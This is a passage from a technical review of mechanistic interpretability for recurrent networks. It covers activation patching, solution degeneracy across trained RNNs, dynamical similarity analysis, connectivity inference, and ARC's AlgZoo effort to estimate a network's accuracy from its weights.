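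*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, presented at an ICML 2026 workshop, takes the same approach to networks with anatomical constraints, trained on the Allen Institute's Visual Behavior dataset from mice. It focuses on VIP neurons, a class of inhibitory cells named after a peptide they produce. Ablations showed that these cells are involved in processing unexpected stimuli and that their contribution depends on when the intervention occurs. Further experiments suggested that the cells' intrinsic timing drives the network's prediction errors, the differences between its predictions and its actual input.

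These results come from networks, and the timing hypothesis still needs a test in mice because a network that reproduces recordings may respond to an intervention quite differently from the brain. *Biologically informed cortical models predict optogenetic perturbations* used fitted RNNs to predict the effects of inactivating a brain area with light, which the training data didn't include. Restricting inhibitory neurons to connections within their own area improved the predictions, but several other biological features didn't help or made them worse. Anatomical constraints are therefore a reason to take the VIP result more seriously, but how much more depends on which constraints the network has.

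### States outside the normal range

A patch combines parts of two runs, and the combination may be a state that the network never reaches by itself. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc. The paper shows that patching enough pairs of states will produce a state outside the natural set if that set has nearly any shape except a box lined up with the axes.

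In a recurrent network, the odd state then becomes the starting point for all later steps. The two units from the first section that store a bit by inhibiting each other are an example. They rest at (0.957, −0.957) or (−0.957, 0.957). The table shows what happens after an intervention at a single step.

| Intervention | Next state | Final state |
|---|---|---|
| Set unit 1 to 0 | (0.74, −0.74) | Original bit |
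| Patch unit 1 with its value from the opposite memory | (0, 0) | Unstable fixed point |
| Patch both units | (−0.957, 0.957) | Opposite bit |
| Add 0.5 to both units | (0.957, −0.957) | Original bit |

Patching one unit leaves both at −0.957, a combination that doesn't occur in either memory. Their inputs cancel, and the network ends up on the saddle, where it stores no bit. Patching along the direction $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ changes both units together and flips the bit.

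Grant and colleagues would call the last row harmless because, although the state is unnatural, the weights cancel the change at the next step. They contrast this with states that activate pathways the network doesn't normally use. If such a pathway produced the output the analyst expected, the experiment would seem to confirm a mechanism that isn't there. The pathway might also have no effect until conditions change. Recurrence makes delayed effects common even for ordinary states. In the MemoryPro task, for example, a patch to the remembered direction would affect the output only after the delay, so the analyst has to keep measuring until then. Comparing patched states with recorded ones at the same step is an easy way to check for unnatural combinations.

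### Recovery and redundancy

The first row of the table shows recovery through feedback. After unit 1 is zeroed for one step, unit 2 still holds the bit and restores unit 1 within a few steps. The same happens with the units reversed, so zeroing each one separately for one step would suggest that neither matters. If the analyst instead keeps unit 1 at zero, the bit in unit 2 slowly fades.

Looped transformers can also recover from an intervention. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) removed a single concept's direction from the state of a model called Ouro during its second loop only. All previously correct answers stayed correct because later loops rebuilt the missing content. Removing ten directions did affect the answers, so the single-direction test had understated what the second loop carries.

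Redundancy causes a related problem even without feedback. Suppose the memory has two identical relays, each with a weight of 3. Zeroing either one leaves an input of 3, which is still above the 1.92 needed to flip the bit, so each relay scores zero even though zeroing both prevents the flip. If each weight is 1.5 instead, zeroing either relay prevents the flip, and the two scores add up to twice the total effect.

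Denoising separates the two cases. In a run without a pulse, setting one relay to 1 flips the bit if the relay's weight is 3 but not if it is 1.5. With larger groups of redundant units, the analyst may have to intervene on many combinations of units, so the number of tests grows quickly.

When two relays are each strong enough to do the job alone, an automated search that removes one connection at a time discards whichever relay it tests first and then has to keep the other. The relay it keeps therefore depends on the order of testing. Conmy and colleagues report a case in a transformer where this order affected the result.

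## Checking whether the mechanism is unique

Murray's network added modulo 3 by shifting the phase of a limit cycle, and the predictions from that explanation held up. But *Phase codes emerge in recurrent neural networks optimized for modular arithmetic* (2023) reports phase codes in only some of the RNNs trained on such a task, so a correct explanation of one network may not apply to another.

Training starts from random weights, and different mechanisms can reach the same loss. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks trained with identical settings reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a handful of types. Some features vary less between training runs than others. In *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks*, the same task and loss produced several internal structures, but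 the units behind the theta rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others in most runs.

Someone explaining one particular network can ignore what other networks do, but someone using a trained network as a hypothesis about a brain needs to consider other solutions, because the brain may use one of them.

### Fixed points across thousands of networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues made the largest early comparison, in *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*. They combined four architectures (vanilla, UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), two activation functions (tanh and ReLU), three network sizes and four strengths of weight penalty. They trained each of the 96 combinations with 30 random seeds, for a total of 2,880 networks per task. The tasks were three-bit memory, generating sine waves at a cued frequency, and context-dependent integration,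 where a cue selects which of two noisy inputs to add up.

They compared geometry with singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA). This method keeps the principal components that hold most of the variance in each network's activity, then finds the linear transformation that best aligns the two sets. To compare topology on the three-bit memory, they turned each network into a graph:

1. Find the fixed points, and make each one a node.
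2. Start 100 runs a small distance from each fixed point, and record where they end.
3. Use the share of runs that go from one fixed point to another as the weight of the edge between them.
4. Order the nodes by the network's output at each one, and measure the distance between the two tables of edge weights.

Geometry differed systematically with architecture and activation function on all three tasks. The graphs for the three-bit memory were very similar across networks, and the networks that learned the sine waves all had roughly the arrangement that Sussillo and Barak found, with an unstable fixed point for each input frequency. For context-dependent integration, however, all the networks had an approximate line attractor, but its topology clustered by activation function. The gated networks also spread the integration over many modes with eigenvalues near 1, whereas the vanilla network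 used one.

Topology varied less partly because it has fewer ways to vary. If one network holds its memories at the corners of a cube and another at the corners of a bent and stretched cube, no linear transformation aligns the two sets of corners exactly, but the graphs can be identical. SVCCA is also sensitive to features unrelated to the task, since untrained ReLU networks were closer to trained ReLU networks than trained tanh networks were.

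Comparing graphs can also miss unusual mechanisms. It requires networks to have the same number of fixed points, so Maheswaranathan and colleagues discarded those that didn't have the most common number. These were less than 10% of the population, but they were the most likely to have an unusual mechanism.

### The activation function changes the circuit

In *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks*, Tolmachev and Engel (2025) tested whether networks with similar topology work in the same way. They used ReLU, sigmoid and tanh units, each with and without Dale's law, which makes every unit either excitatory or inhibitory. For each of the six combinations, they trained 100 networks of 100 units and analysed the best 50.

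Their main task was the context-dependent decision from the section on small circuits, where a cue determines whether colour or motion matters. They computed the fixed points for 50 combinations of inputs, aligned them across networks, and measured the remaining distances. Unlike a graph, this comparison accounts for where the fixed points are. Tanh networks formed a cluster far from the ReLU and sigmoid networks. Their fixed points spread over two sheets, one per context, along which the irrelevant stimulus was still clearly visible, whereas the ReLU and sigmoid networks largely suppressed it.

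Training must have produced most of the difference in fixed points between architectures, because the fixed points were largely indistinguishable once the connections were shuffled. The networks' activity, however, already differed between activation functions in random networks, so training need not have produced most of that difference.

Tolmachev and Engel then fitted latent circuits to the ten best networks of each kind. In ReLU and sigmoid networks, context inhibits the nodes for the irrelevant stimulus. In tanh networks, context pushes the irrelevant nodes to the top of their range and the relevant ones to the bottom, so the two cancel at the output until a stimulus arrives.

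As a small example of how to tell these mechanisms apart, let $u$ be the strength of the irrelevant stimulus, which never exceeds 1 in training.

| Irrelevant stimulus $u$ | Inhibited ReLU node, $\max(0, u - 1.5)$ | Saturated tanh node, $\tanh(2 + 2u)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.964 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.000 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 1.000 |

Within the training range, neither node passes on much. Beyond that range, the stimulus overcomes the inhibition but has almost no further effect on the saturated node. As predicted, strong irrelevant stimuli in simulations of the full networks biased the choices of ReLU and sigmoid networks but did not change those of tanh networks.

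This test matters because each latent circuit had the same activation function as the network it was fitted to, which could have biased the fit towards one mechanism. The full networks' responses to strong stimuli don't depend on the fit. The result also helps explain why Langdon and Engel found inhibition in their rectified networks while Valente and colleagues found gain changes in their tanh networks. Tolmachev and Engel add that people, like the ReLU networks, are affected by strong irrelevant stimuli, as in the Stroop effect, where a colour word printed in another colour slows or misleads the reader.

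They repeated the comparisons of activity and fixed points on two simpler tasks. One was to report whether a number exceeds 0.5, and the other was to remember a number and reproduce it. The networks again formed separate clusters by activation function, although here sigmoid networks were often as far from ReLU networks as from tanh networks.

Even for the three-bit memory, where topology looked universal, networks can't all use the same circuit. A single tanh unit can store a bit by exciting itself, but a ReLU network needs several units per bit because a single ReLU unit is linear above its threshold and has nothing to stop its activity from growing.

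### Measuring the distance between two dynamics

Finding and matching fixed points is laborious, and it is impossible when all an analyst has is recorded activity. Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Geometry*, proposed dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), which works from activity alone:

1. Join each state to a number of earlier states, which makes one long vector per time step.
2. Reduce these vectors to their $r$ leading components, $v(t)$.
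3. Fit a matrix $A$ that predicts the next step, $v(t+1) \approx A\,v(t)$.
4. Do the same for the other network, and find the rotation or reflection $C$ that brings the two matrices closest together:

$$d(A_1, A_2) = \min_{C}\; \lVert A_1 - C A_2 C^{-1} \rVert.$$

The long vectors are there because a nonlinear system can look linear if the description of its state is rich enough.

Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks of different architectures on the three-bit memory task. A classifier could identify the architecture from geometric distances but did little better than chance with DSA distances. In another test, they bent a ring attractor without breaking it, and the DSA distance (here an angle between 0 and π) stayed between 0.05 and 0.12. When they removed neurons to turn the ring into a line, the distance rose to nearly π/2.

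Godara, Tay and Mattar (2026), in *Beyond DSA*, argue that the alignment in the last step is the wrong one. Ostrow and colleagues want to detect conjugacy. Two systems $f$ and $g$ are conjugate if some relabelling of states $h$ turns one into the other, so that $h(f(x)) = g(h(x))$. Many relabellings aren't rotations or reflections. Take

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

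Both systems have a line attractor and one decaying direction, and a linear change of coordinates converts one into the other. But no rotation or reflection does, and applying the formula directly to their matrices gives a distance of 0.83.

To allow for this, Ostrow and colleagues suggest letting $C$ be any invertible matrix if conjugacy is the only question. That solves the problem in this example but makes it easier to match systems that aren't conjugate, because a matrix $C$ that aligns two systems needn't correspond to any relabelling of states. Godara and colleagues give a case where even an infinitely detailed linear description fails to tell such systems apart. The shift on endless sequences of two symbols and the shift on endless sequences of three symbols have equivalent linear descriptions, but they can't be conjugate because they have different numbers of repeating sequences of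 any given period.

Their alternative, conjugacy-based similarity analysis, searches only over alignments that come from candidate relabellings. When they relabelled a system with increasingly strong distortions, the method's distance never exceeded about 0.08, while the DSA distance (scaled for size) rose from zero to between 0.5 and 0.8. However, they tested one-dimensional systems and supplied a family of relabellings that contained the right one. Nobody has such a family for a network of 100 units. The results show that DSA can fail, but not how often it fails on trained RNNs.

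Conjugacy may also be too loose a standard. The systems $x \to 0.5x$ and $x \to 0.8x$ are conjugate under a continuous relabelling, but the second has a memory about three times as long. An analyst interested in memory duration should also compare time constants.

*InputDSA* points out that DSA can also classify two similar systems as different if different inputs drive them, and proposes separating the effect of the inputs before comparing the systems. Other methods compare how activity fluctuates around its average path, including those in *Disentangling Recurrent Neural Dynamics with Stochastic Representational Geometry* and in *Comparing Noisy Neural Population Dynamics Using Optimal Transport Distances* (Nejatbakhsh, Geadah and colleagues, 2025).

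### What makes solutions more or less varied

Different networks or mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which is called degeneracy. In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2025) measured degeneracy in 3,400 tanh networks trained on four tasks: flip-flop memory, sine waves, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, and tracking position from movement. They trained 50 networks per condition and stopped training each one at a similar loss.

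They measured variation in dynamics, weights and behaviour. The measure for dynamics was the average DSA distance between pairs of networks. The measure for weights was the distance between recurrent matrices after reordering the units to match as well as possible. To measure variation in behaviour, they doubled the length of the trial or the delay and took the spread of the errors.

| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
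|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalty favouring low rank or sparse weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

Huang and colleagues found that harder tasks cause more feature learning, meaning that training reshapes a network's internal activity more and relies less on the random features it started with. The weights then move further from their random initial values, and separately trained networks end up with weights that differ more, even though their dynamics become more similar.

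The result for larger networks depends on keeping feature learning constant. Widening a network normally weakens feature learning, which can make the dynamics more varied, so Huang and colleagues scaled the weights and learning rates to prevent this. Simply training a bigger network may give the opposite result. The behaviour column also needs caution, because stronger feature learning made the networks more alike on the training task but less alike on longer trials. The results in the dynamics column are subject to the weaknesses of DSA.

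These measurements describe the solutions that ordinary training finds, which may be a small part of those that exist. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) trains networks one after another and penalises each for activity that a linear model could predict from the activity of earlier networks. On every task tried, the resulting networks worked without fixed-point attractors or slow manifolds. They stored information in continually changing patterns of activity, and some outperformed ordinary networks under difficult new conditions. The attractors that nearly all ordinary networks share therefore result from the task and the training method together, and the task alone doesn't require them.

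### Connectivity that behaviour doesn't reveal

Two networks can also have identical dynamics but different connections. The first section's pair of tanh units stores a bit through mutual inhibition, with weights of −1. If we reverse the sign of the second unit's activity and of every weight into and out of it, the units excite each other with weights of +1, and the output is the same. Whether a connection in a tanh network is "inhibitory" is therefore partly a matter of labelling. Huang and colleagues' measure of weights allows for reordered units but not for reversed signs, so some of the variation it detects may have no effect on what the networks do.

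In *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, Ger and Barak (2026) analyzed networks with connectivity $W = m n^\top / N$, input weights $I$ and output weights $z$. They found that if the units are linear, four overlaps determine the output: $n$ with $m$, $n$ with $I$, $z$ with $m$, and $z$ with $I$. Networks can differ in the overlap of $m$ with $I$, the overlap of $n$ with $z$, and the lengths of the four vectors, and still produce the same output.

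Those six quantities do affect learning. The simplest case is a single linear unit with input weight $a$ and output weight $b$, whose output depends only on the product $ab$. Under gradient descent, the product changes at a rate proportional to $a^2 + b^2$. A unit with weights 1 and 1 behaves like a unit with weights 10 and 0.1, but $a^2 + b^2$ is 2 for the first and about 100 for the second, so the second initially learns about 50 times faster.

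Ger and Barak built two rank-one networks that had the same four visible overlaps but different invisible ones. The networks gave the same outputs, even with noise added to the input. When training on a new task began, their outputs diverged, and the loss plateaued in only one of them. The reduced theory of ten quantities predicted both learning curves.

Invisible quantities can also depend on a network's training history. Ger and Barak trained pairs of identical nonlinear networks on different tasks, one on a flip-flop task and the other on an integration task, and then trained both on a third task. After they added a little noise to the measured overlaps, a classifier could still identify a network's first task from the invisible overlaps but performed at chance with the visible ones. In linear networks trained with plain gradient descent, the invisible quantities did not retain this history,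 because returning to an old task restored them exactly.

The theory covers rank-one networks and assumes very small learning steps, and for nonlinear units it also needs normally distributed weights. Even beyond these conditions, explanations that predict the same behaviour now can differ in what they predict about further training, so predicting the effect of fine-tuning requires more than the current dynamics. For an artificial network, the analyst can also read the weights, but in a brain, watching how an animal learns may be one of the few ways to detect the difference.

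Perturbing the state directly can reveal some of these differences without any learning. For example, the part of $n$ orthogonal to both $m$ and $I$ doesn't affect normal activity. If only one of two otherwise identical linear networks has such a part, a perturbation along it feeds back into that network's activity but not the other's. This is a real difference in wiring, but it doesn't explain how either network normally does its task.

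### Wiring and attractors inferred from recordings

Neuroscientists can usually measure a network's activity but not its weights, and strong recurrence makes it hard to infer the weights from the activity. Das and Fiete (2020) examined this problem in *Systematic errors in connectivity inferred from activity in strongly recurrent networks*. According to Fiete Lab's *Circuit inference biased in strongly recurrent networks and a possible solution* (2020), the inferred connections are biased no matter how much data there is, even when every neuron is recorded.

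The typical error is inferring a connection where none exists. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) attributes this to a mismatch between the real dynamics and the statistical model. Suppose neuron 1 drives neurons 2 and 3, which aren't connected to each other. A model with the right equations subtracts neuron 1's influence and leaves no correlation between the other two. A model with slightly wrong equations subtracts too little and attributes the remaining correlation to a connection between 2 and 3. More data only measures that remaining correlation more precisely. Das and Fiete suggest briefly suppressing the network with a simple input and recording while it is still far from equilibrium, presumably before activity has gone around the network's loops often enough to correlate all the neurons.

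Unrecorded neurons add another source of error, and they can create false attractors. Take the memory unit with a self-weight of 2 and an input $r$, and let a second unit $o$ copy it one step later:

$$m(t+1) = \tanh(2m(t) + 3r(t)), \qquad o(t+1) = m(t).$$

Someone who records only $o$ and the input will find that

$$o(t+1) = \tanh(2\,o(t) + 3r(t-1))$$

fits perfectly at every step. The fitted model has two attractors and a self-connection of 2, but the real unit $o$ has no self-connection and stores nothing. If $m$ lies in another brain area, the recorded area has no memory at all. Pushing $o$ from −0.957 to 0.957 for one step settles the matter. The fitted model predicts that it will stay there, and the real unit returns to −0.957 at the next step.

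Unknown inputs can make different mechanisms look the same. Ostrow and colleagues compared three kinds of decision-making network, which had two attractors, a line attractor, or a single resting state. They chose inputs to the last two so that the paths of all three, averaged over trials, were indistinguishable. Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) could still tell the networks apart because it used the noise in individual trials, which averaging removes.

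The ambiguity also occurs with real recordings. *Interplay between external inputs and recurrent dynamics during movement preparation and execution* fitted a model to motor-cortex activity and found essentially the same error across a wide range of recurrent connection strengths, from zero to strong. Repeating a fit may not expose this problem. *Resolving non-identifiability mitigates systematic errors in simultaneous models of neural tuning* reports that when the data can't determine a model's parameters, the estimates can be consistently wrong instead of widely scattered.

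Constraining the connectivity can help, either with a connectome or by assuming low rank. In *JEDI*, low-rank models fitted to a simulated network's activity recovered how its eigenvalues changed with input frequency, but standard full-rank models didn't. However, the low-rank assumption was known to be right because the simulated network was itself low-rank, and we never know this for a brain.

### A procedure for checking uniqueness

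The following checks go from the cheapest to the most demanding. A claim about one particular network needs only the last three.

1. **Train many seeds.** If one run in ten finds a different solution, ten runs will miss it about 35% of the time, and 30 runs about 4% of the time. Keep the networks with unusual numbers of fixed points and look at them individually.
2. **Change the architecture.** Vary the activation function before anything else, then gating, size and constraints such as Dale's law. Train some networks with a penalty for resembling the earlier ones, since more seeds of the same kind may never find an alternative.
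3. **Compare at several levels.** Report fixed points, time constants and circuits separately. For any measure of distance, include the distance between two sets of runs from the same network, and between trained and untrained networks, to show what counts as small or large.
4. **Choose held-out inputs on which the candidate mechanisms disagree.** Stronger distractors separated inhibition from saturation. Longer delays would separate a true attractor from a slow point. New inputs on which every candidate predicts the same output test generalisation but can't decide between mechanisms.
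5. **Perturb the state as well as the input.** Push the unit or direction that supposedly holds the memory, and check whether the change lasts. Compare pushes within the normal range of activity with pushes outside it, because the latter can expose wiring that the task never uses.
6. **Test the inference on networks with known answers.** For recordings, simulate each rival mechanism, including one driven by hidden inputs, hide the same proportion of units as in the experiment, and run the whole analysis. If it finds attractors in a simulated network that has none, finding them in the real data is not evidence that they exist.

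## Measuring how complete an explanation is

An explanation can pass all of those checks and still cover only part of what a network does. The analyses so far have no common measure of how much they leave out. In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, proposed a demanding measure and released *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny RNNs and transformers to try it on. The networks are trained on simple algorithmic tasks and have between 8 and 1,408 parameters. ARC believes it more or less fully understands an RNN with 32 parameters, but it put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 and did not succeed.

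### Deducing accuracy from the weights

For ARC, explaining why a network performs well means producing a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy, which is deduced from the network's structure instead of inferred from its performance on examples. If a network has to choose among ten positions, an analyst who knows nothing else about it can make a very crude mechanistic estimate of 10%.

ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a network whose input is $n$ bits. Suppose an analyst uses a simple argument from the weights to estimate an average output of 0, but then tries 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 on each. Treating those inputs as a random sample gives an estimate of 1. The mechanistic estimate is $100/2^n$. It uses the observed outputs for the 100 inputs but keeps the estimate of 0 for the rest, because nothing in the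 known structure connects them to the inputs checked. ARC acknowledges that it has no formal definition of "mechanistic".

One way to judge such an estimate is to compare its squared error with that of random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. Testing a network of accuracy $p$ on $N$ random inputs gives a typical error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}$. For the 432-parameter network, which is 95.3% accurate, 10,000 inputs give an error of about 0.2 percentage points. This takes roughly 29 million multiplications, which a laptop can do in under a second, so it is hard to be more accurate than sampling with the same computation. An estimate for a single network might also be close by luck, so ARC averages the squared error over many networks. These are either trained from different random seeds or, with less computation, made by adding noise to one network's weights.

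The other way is surprise accounting, which ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines as

$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}.$$

The first term counts the facts the explanation relies on that could have turned out otherwise. A fact with two equally likely outcomes adds one bit. The second term measures how improbable the behaviour still is for someone who knows those facts.

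ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, which outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. With no explanation, the surprise is 256 bits. Stating that the last gate is an OR takes 1 bit. An OR gate outputs TRUE on three quarters of random inputs, so the remaining surprise is $256\log_2(4/3)$, or about 106 bits. Adding that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other removes the remaining surprise, since either a statement or its negation is always true. The explanation is then 23 bits long, so the total of explanation and surprise has fallen from 256 bits to 23.

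ARC considers a network fully understood when the total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation used to select it. Roughly, the explanation should depend on no more coincidences than training had to produce. Under this rule, even a lookup table can be a good explanation if no other explanation has a lower total surprise.

### Ten parameters

The networks that ARC has studied most find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. They have rectified units without biases, start from a state of zero and read one number per step. After the last number, they produce one output per position, and the position with the largest output is the answer. Each number in the test sequences is an independent draw from a standard normal distribution.

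The smallest network has two units and reads two numbers, so it only has to identify the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a version with hand-picked weights that is always right. Its update is

$$h_1(t+1) = \max(0,\; x_t - h_1 + h_2), \qquad h_2(t+1) = \max(0,\; h_1 - h_2 - x_t),$$

and its two outputs are $h_1 - h_2$ and $h_2 - h_1$. After the first number, $h_1 - h_2$ equals $x_0$, whatever its sign. After the second, $h_1$ is $\max(0, x_1 - x_0)$ and $h_2$ is $\max(0, x_0 - x_1)$. The outputs are then $x_1 - x_0$ for the first position and $x_0 - x_1$ for the second, and the larger one marks the smaller number.

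The trained network only approximates this. ARC proved that the second output minus the first equals $a_0x_0 - a_1x_1$, where both coefficients are positive but change between six wedges of the plane of possible inputs. In the four wedges away from the diagonal $x_0 = x_1$, it is enough to check which coefficient is larger to know that the answer is right. In the two wedges that contain the diagonal, the coefficients agree to about 1 part in $2^{11}$. This small mismatch tilts the network's decision boundary away from the diagonal by about half of $1/2^{11}$ radians at each end. The distribution of inputs looks the same in every direction, so the error rate is the total angle between the two lines as a share of the full circle:

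$$\frac{1}{2\pi \times 2^{11}} \approx \frac{1}{13{,}000}.$$

This estimate is very close to the measured error rate. It took a few operations to compute, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

The total surprise is about 40 bits. The signs of the ten weights, and whether each of the four recurrent weights exceeds 1 in size, account for 14 bits. Comparisons between the coefficients in the four outer wedges account for 4, and the two near-equalities account for 11 each. ARC says this total plausibly matches the optimisation behind the network, because training probably had to produce the two near-equalities. ARC judged this match without measuring it, so "full understanding" is less precise here than the bit count suggests.

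### Thirty-two parameters

Checking every linear region works for two time steps, but the number of regions grows exponentially with depth, and each time step makes an RNN deeper. The surprise of such an explanation would soon exceed the number of bits needed to store the weights, which is an upper limit on the optimisation that went into them. Checking every region would also take more compute than sampling.

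The next network has four units, takes three numbers as input and is 98.5% accurate. ARC found approximate symmetries in its weights, which reduced the number of separate calculations. It produced two estimates that use different symmetries and need different amounts of computation. ARC reports that both roughly match the efficiency of sampling. It is less sure that its understanding of this network is complete by the standard of surprise accounting, but the analysis showed how to improve the network, and a version built by hand is 99.99% accurate.

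### A running maximum in two units

The 432-parameter network has 16 units and reads ten numbers. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for units with recognisable jobs. After rescaling the units, it found that units 2 and 4 receive almost nothing from the other 14. Rounding their weights to whole numbers gives

$$h_2(t+1) = \max(0,\; h_2 + h_4), \qquad h_4(t+1) = \max(0,\; x_t - h_2 - h_4).$$

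Let $M_t = \max(0, x_0, \dots, x_{t-1})$ be the largest number so far, or 0 if all have been negative. The claim is that $h_2(t) = M_{t-1}$ and $h_4(t) = M_t - M_{t-1}$, so unit 2 holds the previous maximum, unit 4 holds the latest increase, and their sum is $M_t$. The sum is correct at the start, when everything is zero. If it is correct at step $t$, then unit 2 becomes $M_t$ at the next step. For unit 4, the identity $\text{ReLU}(a-b) = \max(a,b) - b$, where ReLU is the rectifier, gives

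$$h_4(t+1) = \text{ReLU}(x_t - M_t) = \max(x_t, M_t) - M_t = M_{t+1} - M_t.$$

The new sum is $M_{t+1}$, so the claim holds at every step.

Units 6, 7 and 1 build on this pair:

$$h_6(t+1) = \text{ReLU}(h_2 - x_t), \quad h_7(t+1) = \text{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4 - x_t), \quad h_1(t+1) = \text{ReLU}(h_2 + h_4 + h_6 - h_7 - x_t).$$

Unit 7 compares the new number with the running maximum, and the same identity gives $M_{t+1} - x_t$. Unit 6 receives only $h_2$, which doesn't yet include the previous number $x_{t-1}$, so its value is a leave-one-out maximum (the maximum of everything except $x_{t-1}$) minus $x_t$. In unit 1, the difference $h_6 - h_7$ replaces the running maximum with one that omits a number, which gives the maximum of everything except $x_{t-2}$, minus $x_t$. The table below shows the rounded subcircuit reading four numbers.

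| Number read | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Unit 6 | Unit 7 | Unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

Adding the last number, 0.9, to the bottom row gives a maximum of 1.2 in units 6 and 7 but only 0.9 in unit 1, which leaves out the second number in the sequence. Since the maximum drops without that number, it must be the largest, and 0.9 is the second-largest.

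### Why the features don't give an accuracy

ARC extended the idea by building a 22-unit network by hand, which computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is 99% accurate. But this doesn't explain the trained network, which has only 16 units, most of which ARC couldn't match to units in the handmade network. ARC found recognisable functions for five of the 16, and most of the other 11 have denser connections. The derivation also rounds the weights, and the resulting errors matter more for the more complicated units.

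The handmade network's 99% accuracy is a poor estimate of the trained network's accuracy, off by 3.7 percentage points. Testing the trained network on about 33 random sequences would typically give an equally good estimate. The features give a good idea of how a network could find the second-largest number, but they contain almost no information about why the trained network fails on 4.7% of sequences.

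ARC expects that a competitive estimate would have to combine features like these with the region-by-region calculations from the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to carry out most of the analysis. It posted a challenge to find a mechanistic method that estimates the accuracy of the 432-parameter network as efficiently as sampling does.

### What readers found

Two readers took up the challenge in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One examined the recurrent input to units 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that a simple formula explained 99.2% of its variance, though closer to 95% on some subsets of the data. The formula is a weighted sum of the largest number so far and the second-largest (or zero, if the second-largest is negative), with weights that depend on how long ago the largest arrived. ARC's derivation accounts for this form in units 1, 6 and 7, because a leave-one-out maximum equals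 the largest number so far unless that number is the one left out, in which case it equals the second-largest. The reader could only partly explain how the network's weights produce the pattern, and did not know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

Martin Keane studied that question by setting every input except the two largest to zero. The hidden state then follows a spiral over time, and the output weights convert its angle into a position, much as Murray's network stored a running total as a phase. A second component of the state, about a quarter of the size of the spiral, keeps the network from outputting the position of the largest number. It lowers the output for that position and raises the output for the second-largest number's position.

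Keane then turned the network into a set of linear operators. As in the piecewise-linear networks discussed earlier, each update between inputs is linear for a given set of active units. For each pair of positions, multiplying these updates together gives a single matrix for the rest of the sequence. The two orders of arrival produced very different dynamics. The largest eigenvalue had a magnitude between 0.76 and 1.05 when the largest number came first, and between 1.37 and 2.91 when that number came second. In both cases, two or three dimensions of the matrix accounted for most of its effect on the outputs.

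This is a much fuller account of the algorithm, but one of Keane's results shows why it doesn't give the network's accuracy. With only the two largest numbers present, the network was right 100% of the time. All of its errors on full sequences therefore depend on the other eight numbers, which the simplified analysis removes. A respondent asked Keane for an estimate of the accuracy and noted that the correlations would have to be derived from the weights rather than observed. Keane's later analysis made some progress towards this but did not produce an estimate.

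The challenge appears to remain open. ARC's main success since then is with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which are feedforward networks, and only with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that follows an approximate distribution of activity from layer to layer without running the network on any input. With four hidden layers of 256 units, it sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. The method ignores complicated correlations that training can make important, so it needs changes before it can work on trained networks. ARC expects even random RNNs to be much harder, because every step uses the same weights and more structure can arise by chance.

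### Is the standard too strict?

ARC's standard is looser than formal proof. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), by Gross, Agrawal, Chan and colleagues, proved lower bounds on the accuracy of a small transformer. Checking every input gave the tightest bound and the longest proof. Proofs that used more of the network's structure gave better bounds for their length, so in that sense they captured more understanding. But a proof has to allow for the worst possible interaction between parts of the network, even if the interaction is incidental, and ARC thinks this makes proofs unworkable for large networks. A mechanistic estimate may instead assume that parts are unrelated until someone points out a connection. For the same transformer, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proved bounds were. (Program extraction, covered earlier,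 can produce a program with a proof of correctness, but that proof is about the program and not the network.)

Such a demanding standard is easiest to justify for rare failures. ARC gives the example of a catastrophe that happens only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who understands this structure can estimate the probability, $10^{-18}$, from about three million samples, while observing the catastrophe directly would take around $10^{18}$ samples. A description of how the network normally succeeds doesn't help make this estimate. Similarly, a comment on *Some lessons learned from studying indirect object*, a post about a circuit in GPT-2 Small, says that analysts can ignore noise when explaining good performance, but that explaining success isn't enough to understand failures.

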